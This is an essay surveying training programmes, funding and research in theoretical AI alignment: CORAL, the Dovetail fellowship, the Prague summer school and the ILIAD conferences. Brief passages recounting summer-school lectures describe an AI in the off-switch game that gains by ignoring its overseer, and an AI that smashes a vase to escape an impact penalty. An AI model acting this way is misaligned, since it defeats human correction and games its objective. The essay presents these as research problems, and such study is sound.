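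That year the team also won a contract from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that pays for speculative research. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to check AI systems against mathematical models of the world they act in. Such models need a way to express uncertainty without relying on exact probabilities, and credal sets are one. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists Kosoy's project as "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", with Manheim, Appel and Szucs on the team. The planned work included regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners and a theory of learning from partly specified hypotheses.

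Ashgro, in America, held the British contract, and ALTER was its subcontractor in Israel. ALTER explained at the end of 2024 that it employed Kosoy and charged for a little of Manheim's time, while Kosoy led the research and managed the team in the United States. Employing Kosoy was the least visible thing ALTER did for the agenda, and possibly the most useful, because she could lead an international team without first building an organisation to employ herself. ALTER also benefited, because contract income came without the restrictions that funders attach to grants, and it could spend some of that income on lobbying for iodised salt.

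By mid-2025 Kosoy's group had become a separate organisation, CORAL, with its own new funding, though ALTER still did some of its administration. ALTER (2025) also reported that Szucs was leaving to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or alignment. That left Kosoy and Appel, who had worked together since before ALTER existed.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal on Manifund, Kosoy asked for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher. She proposed to train the new person and write papers with them on CORAL's three main subjects: how a learner can take advantage of a world built from recurring parts, which might greatly reduce the data and computation it needs; agents that reason about their own thinking; and how several such agents behave together. Kosoy said the likely causes of failure were not finding anyone suitable, hiring someone who wasn't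 skilled enough, and choosing an unproductive direction. The proposal raised no money and received no comments.

In the same appeal, Kosoy put the past year's spending at about $400,000. The money came from ARIA, the donor lottery, SFF, MIRI and the LTFF, with MIRI and the LTFF making their grants to Kosoy personally. So the agenda was not short of support when its training schemes failed. In the first half of 2025, Kosoy's team secured additional money but cancelled the mentorship programme for lack of funds. The funders seem to have been more willing to pay for research by people they knew than to pay for training people they didn't, though none has said whether Kosoy asked them to fund the programme or, if so, why they declined.

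CORAL's funding was fairly secure in mid-2026. ALTER described CORAL's work as "substantively separate" from its own and funded until about the end of 2027. The money came from Open Philanthropy (by then Coefficient Giving) and from what ALTER called "AISI / ARIA" (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute), and it still covered Kosoy's salary through ALTER. The "AISI / ARIA" money evidently did not come from the original contract, because ARIA now marks Kosoy's project as closed, along with six of the other 21 in that part of the programme. A more likely source is the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that AISI runs and ARIA helps to pay for. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists learning theory among the fields of the fund's first grants but does not mention CORAL.

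### CORAL's papers

CORAL publishes in venues where most theoretical alignment research does not appear. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), the main specialist meeting in learning theory. It extends infra-Bayesian regret bounds from bandits to a wider class of problems that includes simple forms of reinforcement learning. COLT's *Conference Program* for 2026 lists Kosoy's "Ambiguous Online Learning". Other researchers have begun to test infra-Bayesianism in software, as in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

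This partly answers Shimi's complaint that machine-learning venues almost never publish conceptual alignment research. A reviewer can check a regret bound without having an opinion about AI risk, so an apprentice in this agenda can get outside feedback and a publication that counts towards an academic job. But the reviewers judge the result as learning theory, so their approval does not show that it brings anyone closer to a safe AI system.

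Kosoy had shown that a learner could keep its regret to about √T over T rounds in a large class of infra-Bayesian bandit problems, but earlier papers had left open whether it could do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time. In October 2026 Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, who works at CORAL, found a special case in which it can. The learner's options are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the learner's choice with the average outcome. An adversary may pick any outcomes that satisfy the equations on average.

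Their first method has the learner play whichever option looks best for a block of n rounds and average the results, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. The learner represents its guess about which average outcomes are possible as an ellipsoid, and enlarges it only when the evidence requires. The early ellipsoids are too small and leave out some bad outcomes, so options look better than they are.

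If the average fits the guess, the block adds at most about √n to the regret. If it doesn't, the block may add as much as n, but the learner enlarges the ellipsoid, which it can do only about log n times. With T/n blocks, total regret is roughly n log n + T/√n. The best block length is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of about T^(2/3).

In their second method, the learner stops as soon as the outcomes differ enough from its guess, instead of waiting for the end of a block. This reduces regret to about √T, which no method can improve on except by constant or logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, regret after a million rounds is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

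The result depends on the shape of the set of possible outcomes. If the set is a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in more dimensions) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. Kosoy and Pathak call their work a small step towards the learners that alignment would need. That seems right, since an AI system's real surroundings are unlikely to fit a model that uses a ball and linear constraints.

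Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, after months of brainstorming with OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra, working from their accumulated notes, then improved the bound to √T. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, which Kosoy and Pathak revised over many rounds.

In 2025 Kosoy wanted to pay two to four people to turn sketches into rigorous expositions and prove basic results about them. An AI model can now do some of that, so a summer of such work is worth less to the agenda than when she proposed it. It may still be how a person learns enough to choose the next problem.

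## Dovetail: a paid fellowship led by one researcher

Five months before Kosoy advertised the summer programme she could not fund, Alex Altair began recruiting for a similar one with $60,000 from the LTFF. Altair was an independent researcher in his mid-thirties. According to Dovetail's *Contributors*, he had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar and had twice dropped out of college. He later named his group Dovetail because he wanted people to associate it with a research agenda rather than with him.

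### From a camp project to a paid fellowship

Altair first tried leading other people at AI Safety Camp. In early 2024 he and a team of six spent a few hours a week on the agent structure problem, the question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. Something behaves like an agent if it steers its surroundings towards particular outcomes across a wide range of environments. Altair's working guess is that the structure consists of a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of which results are better.

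His write-up, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, explains why the simplest version of the idea fails. A look-up table could list a good action for every possible sequence of observations, and so behave perfectly without planning. One remedy is to limit the length of a policy's description, since the table needs a row for every sequence. With two possible observations at each step, twenty steps require about a million rows. The environments must also be varied enough, because a policy that always follows the left-hand wall will get out of any maze without loops but has none of the structure Altair is looking for. He hoped for a theorem that would give the minimum agent structure a program must have, based on its length, running time and performance. He would have been just as pleased with a proof that no such theorem exists.

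The camp was too short for the team to find and prove a version of the theorem. They read related work and tried to work out what "structure" and "model" could mean mathematically, but spent most of the three months learning the background. Alfred Harwood, a team member with a doctorate in physics, continued to work with Altair part-time.

In September 2024 Altair advertised a fellowship in *Work with me on agent foundations*. He kept most of the camp project's structure but offered $25 an hour, roughly what a graduate student earns, and a decent chance of an extension after three months. He also wanted people more committed to agent foundations than his camp team had been. He suggested 20 hours a week, partly to make the grant last and partly because he thought people get less out of additional hours on a large abstract problem. Applicants who passed two interviews received $200 to spend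 four to eight hours developing a project proposal, which they discussed with him in a third interview.

According to Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, from early 2025, fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three: José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in São Paulo; Dalcy Ku, an undergraduate at Harvard; and Daniel C, a master's student at Imperial College London. Harwood joined automatically as the fourth fellow. Altair noticed that most applicants either already belonged to the agent-foundations community or seemed to be applying for anything vaguely related to AI. He turned some people down because their mathematics was too weak, and others because it was so strong that he could not help them.

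### Six weeks of work in three months

By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid the four fellows about $24,000. At $25 an hour, that is about 960 hours, or an average of 240 hours each, which is about six weeks of full-time work over the three-month fellowship. This was less than Altair had budgeted but well above the minimum for an AI Safety Camp team.

Pay averaged $6,000 per fellow. Another $3,840 went on a website, illustrations, copy-editing and recorded talks, which left more than half of the grant for an extension of three or four months. Altair also looked for contractors to write machine-checkable proofs of two theorems in the programming language Lean, but gave up because of the likely cost. The LTFF had allowed him to keep the whole grant as salary. He expected to have spent about $60,000 on the project by the end of the extension.

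In the first three months, the fellows published four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts. Altair encouraged explainers because most research is badly explained and because writing one shows newcomers what they don't yet understand. He accepted that explainers took time from new research. Harwood's *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* explains a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which has more than 1,700 citations and which Harwood called "notoriously unfriendly to readers".

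### A regulator that sees only part of its world

Harwood then generalised the theorem. Conant and Ashby's regulator observes a system and takes an action, and the system and the action together determine an output. The regulator's task is to make the output as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Conant and Ashby showed that the best regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, unless it randomises between actions that have the same result. They concluded that every good regulator must be a model of its system. But they assumed that the regulator sees the whole system and that no other source of randomness affects the output.

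Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops both restrictions. The regulator observes X, which may only partly reveal the system's state S. Harwood calls a regulator good if it achieves the lowest possible output entropy and doesn't randomise or complicate its behaviour unnecessarily. He proves that a good regulator always takes the same action after the same observation, and also after any two observations that give the same probabilities for S. It therefore behaves as if it worked out P(S|X), the probability of each state given the observation, and ignored everything else about X.

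The proof uses the fact that mixing two distributions never gives less entropy than their weighted average:

H(λP + (1 − λ)Q) ≥ λH(P) + (1 − λ)H(Q)

Suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another after a particular observation. With its responses to all other observations fixed, P is the overall distribution of outputs if it always takes the first action after that observation, and Q is the distribution if it always takes the second. Randomising gives a mixture of P and Q, so the regulator would do at least as well by always choosing whichever action gives the lower entropy. If P and Q differ, it would do strictly better. For example, if one action always turns a lamp red and the other always turns it green, always taking the same action gives an entropy of zero, but tossing a coin to choose gives one bit.

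John Wentworth had proved a similar result for a regulator that maximises expected utility, but was not sure it would hold for entropy. A utility maximiser can choose the best action for each observation separately, but an entropy minimiser can't, because a lamp that is always red after one observation and always green after another is predictable in each case but unpredictable overall. Harwood avoided this problem by changing the response to one observation at a time.

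One reader replied that an ordinary thermostat keeps a room at the chosen temperature without modelling or learning anything. The theorem leaves out time and feedback, and does not require the output to be near a target. For example, a heater that always left the room at 50 degrees would have a perfectly predictable output. Harwood answered that this was a toy model, and that he wanted to settle Wentworth's question, not to make better thermostats. The reader is right that the theorem has little bearing on practical control. Harwood also acknowledged that "model" can mean very little here, since in some cases a good regulator does the same thing whatever its input. The theorem covers only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show that a regulator has any particular internal structure.

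### Why there were no papers

Altair said the fellows lacked papers because they did not yet have results worth publishing. He knew of AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS projects that had led to papers in about the same time, but most centred on experiments. Within three months, a team can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse what happens, and it often has a coherent paper even if the hypothesis was wrong. Other projects had leaders who had done more research, such as professors who could hand out small problems from an established laboratory. Altair thought a skilled writer might have turned his fellows' work into papers, but that reading them would mostly have been a waste of time.

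Onboarding took up most of the fellowship. In the advertisement, Altair had estimated that his camp team needed about six weeks to understand the agent structure problem. After the fellowship, he wrote that it "still takes about three months to on-board people". The fellows worked nearly twenty hours a week and the camp team only a few, yet both groups spent most of three months learning. The ideas may need time to sink in, Altair may have been able to explain them only so fast, or the fellows may have learned more. His figure is based on his impression of two small groups, so it is a rough guide for other organisers.

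He also thought the shortage of results was partly "a skill issue on my part", because he could think of people who had produced similar research in three months. He had not produced a result of his own in three years. He had received funding and almost entirely positive anonymous feedback, but he had seen others get both and, in his opinion, use the money poorly. He was teaching himself graduate mathematics and could hold his own in technical conversations, but he could not keep up with four people's technical projects, even when he had assigned them.

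Altair let the fellows work on whatever interested them most, which led to four separate projects. As a result, they collaborated less and he was less useful to each of them. He later suspected that some would have been just as happy with a different project, so he could have grouped them. The fellows read papers and textbooks together, but the weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, and he wished he had asked everyone to present their project a few weeks in.

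### The cohort of November 2025

ARIA paid for the next cohort, which Altair led with Harwood. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, as one of 15 "opportunity seeds" with budgets of up to £500,000. These projects can last up to two years and must normally release their work under open licences. The list also includes an active project led by Kosoy at CORAL, which explains CORAL's "AISI / ARIA" money more directly than the Alignment Project does.

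Dovetail (2025) invited applications by 15 September for a group of about four to six people. Fellows could work anything from half-time to full-time, with full-time pay set at £36,000 a year. The fellowship lasted ten weeks, with some places extended to a year. Altair and Harwood again estimated that people would need about six weeks to see how the concepts related to the research problems, which would leave four weeks for research. They did not expect results in ten weeks and asked only for a write-up of some kind.

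Work began in November. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists five closing talks in January and February 2026, including an introduction to computational mechanics by Léo Cymbalista and a talk on world models by Margot Stakenborg. Another fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, had taken up a problem from Dovetail's call for applications, which was to find a more plausible set of goals for a recent theorem about what capable agents must know.

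### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The theorem comes from *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). It concerns an agent in a world with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or several such sequences joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. An agent is δ-optimal for goals of depth n if its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

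Richens and colleagues proved that an outsider can reconstruct the world's probabilities from such an agent's choices. Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If the agent does not randomise and can see the full state of the world, the outsider's estimate p̂ satisfies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.056 for goals of depth 201 and 0.0056 for goals of depth 20,001. So the better an agent is at long, complicated goals, the more accurately an observer can infer how the world works from the agent's choices.

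For example, suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The outsider gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent can turn left first and then have the door open on at most k of its next 100 pushes, or turn right first and then have the door open on more than k. Its first turn commits it to one alternative. When k is 50, a good agent turns right, and when k is 90, it turns left. A perfect agent switches from right to left when k reaches 70, and dividing 70 by 100 gives the probability that the door opens.

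The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices reveal this information. The theorem does not require a separate component that stores the probabilities or a planner that uses them. Even a look-up table would reveal the same probabilities if it gave the right action for every goal and history. In 2024, Altair listed the claim that successful policies contain a model of their environment as a possible theorem about agent structure. Richens and colleagues later proved a version of it, but the original question about internal structure remains open.

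### Cifuentes's extensions

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The outsider now looks at which first action is more probable. Suppose one alternative would succeed 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. With δ = 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time, so it must choose the better alternative with at least 70 per cent probability. It can favour the worse alternative only when the better one's chance of success is no more than 62.5 per cent. As the number of pushes of the door increases, this can happen over a smaller fraction of the range of k.

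For goals of depth 2n + 1, the new bound is:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

At depth 201, with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.2 as before, the maximum error rises from 0.056 to about 0.087. The proof also requires δ to be below 0.5, because at 0.5 an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and still meet the standard, and its choices would reveal nothing.

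Cifuentes then showed that the same bound holds when the agent cannot observe the full state of the world, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. It also has unlimited time, so after the first step it can move at random until it has happened to take the relevant action in the relevant state often enough. It only has to judge correctly which alternative is more likely, and for that it must know the probability.

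Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on these features of the goals. If the goals were about what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Real agents usually face time limits and must rely on their observations, so the extension to partly hidden worlds is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

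The last extension comes closest to what Dovetail's call had asked for. The original proof uses goals with an enormous number of alternatives, but for agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes needs only two, a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the door opens on 20 per cent of pushes. A perfect agent would choose to bet on seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) over one success (0.20), but would choose one success over eight failures (0.17). These two choices show that p, the chance that the door opens, is between about 0.188 and 0.204. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.001 instead of 0.01 when n is 10,000.

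The paper is dated 4 February 2026, about three months after Cifuentes joined Dovetail, so a theory paper is possible in that time. It helped that Richens and colleagues had already supplied definitions, a proof and assumptions that someone could try to remove, whereas Altair's camp team had still been deciding what their theorem should be about. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also extended the theorem to partly hidden worlds. They assume that the world resets between episodes, which lets an outsider recreate the same situation and question the agent repeatedly. Some extension of this kind would therefore probably have appeared without Dovetail, though not necessarily the version with simpler goals.

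### The summer 2026 fellowship

Dovetail (2026) invited applications for another ten-week fellowship, again funded by ARIA and led by Altair and Harwood. Pay rose to £30 an hour, or £62,400 a year for full-time work. A fellow working 40 hours a week would earn £12,000 over the ten weeks, compared with about £6,900 at the previous rate. Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) shared the advertisement in its April bulletin, and applications closed on 17 May.

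The funding came with tighter conditions. In 2025 Dovetail had preferred applicants based in the UK, but it now required them to live there and have the right to work. Faustino and Ku would not have qualified while studying in Brazil and the United States. Fellows had to start by 1 June and finish by mid-August. These dates fit Dovetail's 2025 statement that the ARIA grant would pay for more team members "over the next year". The earlier call had offered some fellows an extension to a full year, but this one did so only if Dovetail could find the money. Dovetail still estimates that onboarding takes six weeks, which would leave a fellow who finishes in August about four weeks for research. If onboarding takes three months, as Altair reported after the first cohort, the fellow would not complete it before the fellowship ended.

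## The Prague summer school and the agent-foundations conferences

A ten-week fellowship suits people who have already decided to try theoretical research, but those who are only curious, or have a thesis to finish, can more easily spare a few days. Since 2018 a summer school in Prague has catered for newcomers to alignment, and since 2024 a group of organisers now called Iliad has held conferences for people already working on alignment theory.

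### Six schools in nine summers

The Human-aligned AI Summer School first met in 2018. The organisers planned another for summer 2019, timed so that people could also attend a rationality camp in the Czech countryside (*Epistea Summer Experiment*). They then held none until August 2022, a gap that covers the pandemic, and they held none in 2023. Since 2024 they have planned one every July, and the sixth was due to run from 13 to 16 July 2026.

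Each edition since 2022 has lasted four days. The school has close ties to Charles University. Privacy Salon's events listing *Human-aligned AI Summer School* gives the university's Center for Theoretical Study as the venue for what was evidently the 2022 edition. Jan Kulveit, who works at the university and at the research group ACS, lectured in 2025, and Tomáš Gavenčiak posted the organisers' updates that year. Before the 2022 edition, the organisers sought students and other volunteers to help with venues and logistics, according to *prg.ai newsletter #25*, from a Prague AI association.

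In 2018 AI Safety Camp was also about to meet in Prague, with many of the same organisers and participants as the summer school. One organiser explained that the school had talks by senior researchers, coffee breaks and university backing but left little time for participants' own research, while the camp had plenty of research time but almost none of the school's other features.

The school assumes that participants already understand current machine learning, so it suits doctoral students and industry researchers better than complete beginners. In 2022 it also invited evolutionary biologists, behavioural economists and specialists in statistical mechanics. Refine, which began the same month as that year's school, also wanted outsiders but had no good way to reach them. A four-day school is a smaller commitment for such people than a three-month incubator, though the organisers have not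 published how many came.

In late June 2025, a month before the fifth school, the organisers still had places available and funding to help some applicants attend (*Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*, 2025).

### The lectures of 2018

One participant in the first school tried to write down about 15 hours of talks before forgetting them. The result, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, shows that the programme was mostly theory.

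Daniel Filan lectured on value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, finds the reward that best explains someone's behaviour. The result depends heavily on how rational the machine assumes the person to be. If it watches a beginner lose at chess and assumes perfect play, it has to conclude that the beginner wanted to lose.

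Daniel Braun presented a theory of bounded rationality that offers a more realistic assumption. A person starts with habitual probabilities for each option, and thinking hard enough to depart from them has a cost. The person then settles on the probabilities that maximise:

expected utility − (1/β) × information cost

The information cost measures how far the final probabilities are from the habitual ones, and a higher β gives this cost less weight. Suppose someone has ten routes to work and by habit takes each equally often. One route is worth 1 and the others 0. If β is 2, the person takes the best route 45 per cent of the time, and if β is 5, 94 per cent. A machine using this model would not infer from the other journeys that the person prefers bad routes. The information cost has the same mathematical form as the penalty that Benjamin Kolb's team later compared with quantilizers at AI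 Safety Camp.

The school also covered games in which an AI earns the same reward as a person but does not know what the person wants. In the off-switch game, the AI can act, do nothing, or let the person decide whether to stop it. If an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1, by the AI's estimate, acting is worth 0.2 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 if they block only bad actions, so the AI has a reason not to disable the switch. But if the person misjudges more than 40 per cent of cases, the AI does better by ignoring them. The argument for deferring to people therefore depends on the same assumption about human rationality as value learning.

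Victoria Krakovna covered how to stop an AI from causing damage that its instructions never mentioned. One idea is to penalise any difference from what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. But an AI rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt might then smash it to avoid the penalty, because the vase would have broken anyway. An alternative, "relative reachability", penalises the AI only for making some state of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Rescuing the vase makes no state harder to reach, so the AI has no reason to break it afterwards.

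Abram Demski of MIRI gave two talks on agent foundations. One was about a peculiarity of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, a rival to Leonard Savage's better-known foundation for decision theory. Under Savage's axioms an agent's preferences determine its probabilities, but under Jeffrey and Bolker's they generally don't. Suppose Anna thinks rain, cloud and sun equally likely and values them at 1, 0 and −1. Ben gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and values of 2/3, 0 and −2. Despite these differences, they rank every possible piece of news about the weather in the same order, so nobody could tell from their preferences which of them holds which probabilities. For instance, both would rather hear "no sun" than "cloud", and neither cares whether they hear "cloud" or "no cloud".

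The participant thought this challenged agent designs that rely on Bayesian updating, but was not sure. Several people, including the participant, were confused by the end and asked Demski what the talk had meant, even though the participant was keen enough to write up the talks from memory the following week. Checking Anna and Ben's case by hand takes ten minutes, which a lecture seldom allows.

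### The turn towards current models

By 2024 the balance had changed, and three of the six topics in *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024) were about existing models: training language models on people's judgements of their answers, evaluating models' behaviour, and interpreting how they work internally. The fourth topic was theory, which the organisers justified as a way to reach results that apply beyond current systems. The fifth was alignment in settings where many people and AI systems interact, which makes it unclear whose goals an AI should serve. The sixth was an overview of the field.

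The 2025 programme had three parts. The technical part was entirely about machine-learning practice, and covered evaluations, interpretability, ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The strategy part covered forecasts, governance and the economics of AI, including the risk that people gradually lose influence without any single disaster. The theory was in the third part, "foundational frameworks", which covered agency, bounded rationality, realistic models of goal-directed behaviour, and cooperation among many agents.

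The ten speakers reflected this mixture. Evan Hubinger, the former MIRI intern, spoke remotely from Anthropic, and Noah Siegel came from Google DeepMind. Lewis Hammond, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Kulveit represented work on multi-agent systems. None of them came from Dovetail, CORAL or Orthogonal, the three groups listed under agent foundations in the 2025 count of the field.

The 2026 summer school had five topics, none of them called agent foundations (*Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026*, 2026). One was how developers now train models after their initial training, including how they give models a consistent character. Another checked each of the classic arguments for AI risk against a decade of evidence.

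The topic closest to older theory was "representational alignment". It included the natural abstraction hypothesis, a favourite subject of John Wentworth's, which holds that very different learners will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts. It also included the more recent Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' internal representations converge as the networks become more capable. Both bear on the diamond problem from agent foundations. If a machine's concepts reliably came to match people's, a goal stated in those concepts might survive a change in the machine's theory of the world. Researchers can now study how far this happens by comparing trained networks, which they could not do when Soares and Fallenstein described the problem in 2014.

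The school has followed the field, which makes sense for an audience of machine-learning researchers, but a participant who wants to do mathematical theory gets at most a few lectures on it. The organisers' calls from 2024 to 2026 give no figures for how many earlier participants went into research. Someone who knows enough machine learning to be admitted, and is curious enough to apply, may well have been heading into research already.

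### ILIAD

The first field-wide conference on theoretical alignment took place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped for more than a hundred researchers, and about 120 came. Tickets were free, some people received help with travel, and the venue had shared rooms for 60 per cent of the participants.

ILIAD brought agent foundations together with fields that had developed largely separately, including singular learning theory, which Timaeus uses to study training, and computational mechanics, the study of what information about the past a system must store to predict the future. The planned speakers included James Crutchfield, one of the physicists who developed computational mechanics, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and Wentworth, who was to direct one of the conference's tracks. Beginners had once needed an invitation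 to a MIRI workshop to meet the leading theorists, but anyone could apply to ILIAD, which gathered most of them in one place.

Part of the 2024 programme was sessions on set topics, and the rest was an "unconference", in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. Iliad (2025) kept tickets free and switched to the unconference format for the second conference, ODYSSEY, held at Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August 2025. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at the third, AENEID, from 3 to 7 August 2026.

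The organisers of an unconference don't have to decide which questions matter, and theorists disagree about that more than most researchers do. The format also favours people who already know the field, because newcomers have to choose between sessions whose titles they may not understand.

### Agent Foundations at Carnegie Mellon

A smaller conference, held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 3 to 7 March 2025 with places for 30 to 40 people, stayed closer to MIRI's old subjects. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited applicants to "endlessly debate your favored decision theory" and listed several, including updateless decision theory, in which an agent carries out the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Other topics were embedded agency, reasoning with limited resources, and whether an agent that can modify itself would keep making decisions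 in the same way.

The third meeting in the series was planned for 2 to 6 March 2026, with about 35 people. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues announced it on behalf of Iliad, which by then was running both conferences. The topics still included decision theory, along with learning theory, causality, world models and logical induction, the theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

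Thirty-five people is several times the combined staff of the dedicated agent-foundations groups, so most of those at Carnegie Mellon must have come from universities or other parts of alignment, or have been working independently. For an independent researcher whose only regular readers are strangers on a forum, the conference may be the only week of the year with people who can follow the work.

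### Somewhere to publish

Conceptual research is short of venues. Kosoy gets round this by writing for learning theorists, but that works only for results that look like learning theory. ILIAD's organisers set up their own venue. Other fields, such as game theory and cybernetics, had gained momentum from an early conference followed by a journal, and the organisers hoped to do the same for alignment.

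The first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The organisers were satisfied with the papers' quality and relieved to have received enough submissions, which had been their main worry (Iliad, 2025). But publication took more than eight months, though they thought it should take two at most. They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. None of the organisers had made the proceedings their main job, and the work became a burden.

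For the second issue, Iliad planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an exceptional one. One reviewer of each accepted paper would receive another $100 or so to write a "reviewer abstract", a summary the reviewer would have liked to read before starting, which would appear beside the authors' own abstract. The fees are small for a specialist's time, but with about 25 submissions and two useful reviews of each, the reviews alone would cost some $10,000.

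The editors decide whether a topic is within the journal's scope by asking whether it is worth studying and whether any other venue could review it substantially better. They therefore turn away nearly all work on interpretability, which already has good journals and conferences, but would accept a paper that only collects and compares definitions of "agent". Academic editors often reject such surveys as unoriginal, although a newcomer might find one more useful than a theorem.

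The organisers believed that academics and alignment researchers were each partly right about the other. Academics complain that alignment researchers reinvent existing ideas and ignore their strongest critics, while alignment researchers complain that academics are slow, cautious and too fond of credentials. A journal with expert reviewers might reduce the reinvention and neglect of critics, and a two-month limit might reduce the delays, but papers in the first issue had been neither matched with experts nor handled quickly enough.

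The proceedings were also non-archival, so authors could publish the same paper elsewhere. This makes submission easy, but the paper counts for little in an academic career. The organisers have since begun work on a full journal. *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out their plans, criticises workshops as a substitute because they have poor quality filters, cost a lot to attend and do not produce formal publications. Forum posts appear at once, but only the most popular get a careful expert reading. The new journal will keep paid review and reviewer abstracts and automate some of the editors' work. Whether universities will count its papers depends on its reputation, which it has not yet had time to build.

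### From a conference to a month-long course

Iliad has also moved into longer training. After a pilot residency with PIBBSS, it split the idea into two programmes in 2026 and announced them together. One is a taught course called the Intensive, and the other is a three-month mentored fellowship. People who do well in the course can go on to the fellowship.

The first Intensive ran in London for four weeks in April 2026, with about six and a half hours of learning between ten and six each weekday. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants, selecting mainly for mathematical ability. When a prospective applicant asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses were enough, an organiser said they were, since "Claude can fill in the rest".

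Each of the 20 days had its own subject. Agent foundations got one day, and four neighbouring days covered reinforcement learning, reward learning, world models and idealised agents such as AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Five days dealt with how neural networks learn, four with interpretability and three with safety guarantees. The first three days of the programme introduced alignment as a problem and a field.

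This covers more topics than a fellowship like Dovetail's and goes into more depth than a school like Prague's. At six and a half hours a day, it adds up to about 130 hours, nearly nine times the hours of talks at the 2018 summer school. Students spend much of that time on problem sheets and coding instead of listening, and the organisers' early impression was that they liked this. The AFFINE seminar, another month-long theory programme from the same period, left far more time unstructured.

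Iliad published the teaching materials, including lecture notes, exercises and solutions, which about 20 people had helped write. They may remain useful after the cohorts have finished. Alignment theory still has no agreed curriculum, but a student in a city with no alignment researchers can now work through one possible version.

Iliad then expanded quickly. Its autumn programme included Intensives in September, October and November, and an August edition in Berkeley that started a week after AENEID began, so that people could attend both. It had planned one autumn fellowship, starting in September, but added three more, starting in October, November and December. Iliad (2026) explained that "timelines are short" and also cited the number and quality of applicants. Funders have often cited short timelines as a reason not to train theorists, whereas Iliad concludes that people should enter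 the field sooner. That helps only if a theorist who starts in December can contribute before the decisive period. Iliad also needs mentors for four overlapping cohorts, in a field where mentors are scarce.

### What a few days can do, and what they cost

A conference offers many more possible conversations than a fellowship. Dovetail's first cohort of four fellows and their leader could form ten pairs, while thirty-five people at Carnegie Mellon can form 595. A participant there could spend half an hour with each of the others in 17 hours, which is possible in five days. With 120 people it would take nearly 60 hours, so nobody at ILIAD could meet everyone for that long, and a shy newcomer might meet few people at all. The smaller conference is better for getting to know a field, while the larger one is better for finding someone, such as a physicist, who has already solved part of your problem.

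Attendees can also pick up vocabulary by hearing many short talks in a row. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim describes learning new terms this way at an alignment workshop in London, and finding senior people easy to approach because everyone had been through the same selection. That workshop was not about theory, and theoretical terms are harder to learn just by listening. Someone can learn in an afternoon that "infra-Bayesian" has to do with worst cases and still need months of study before they can prove a regret bound.

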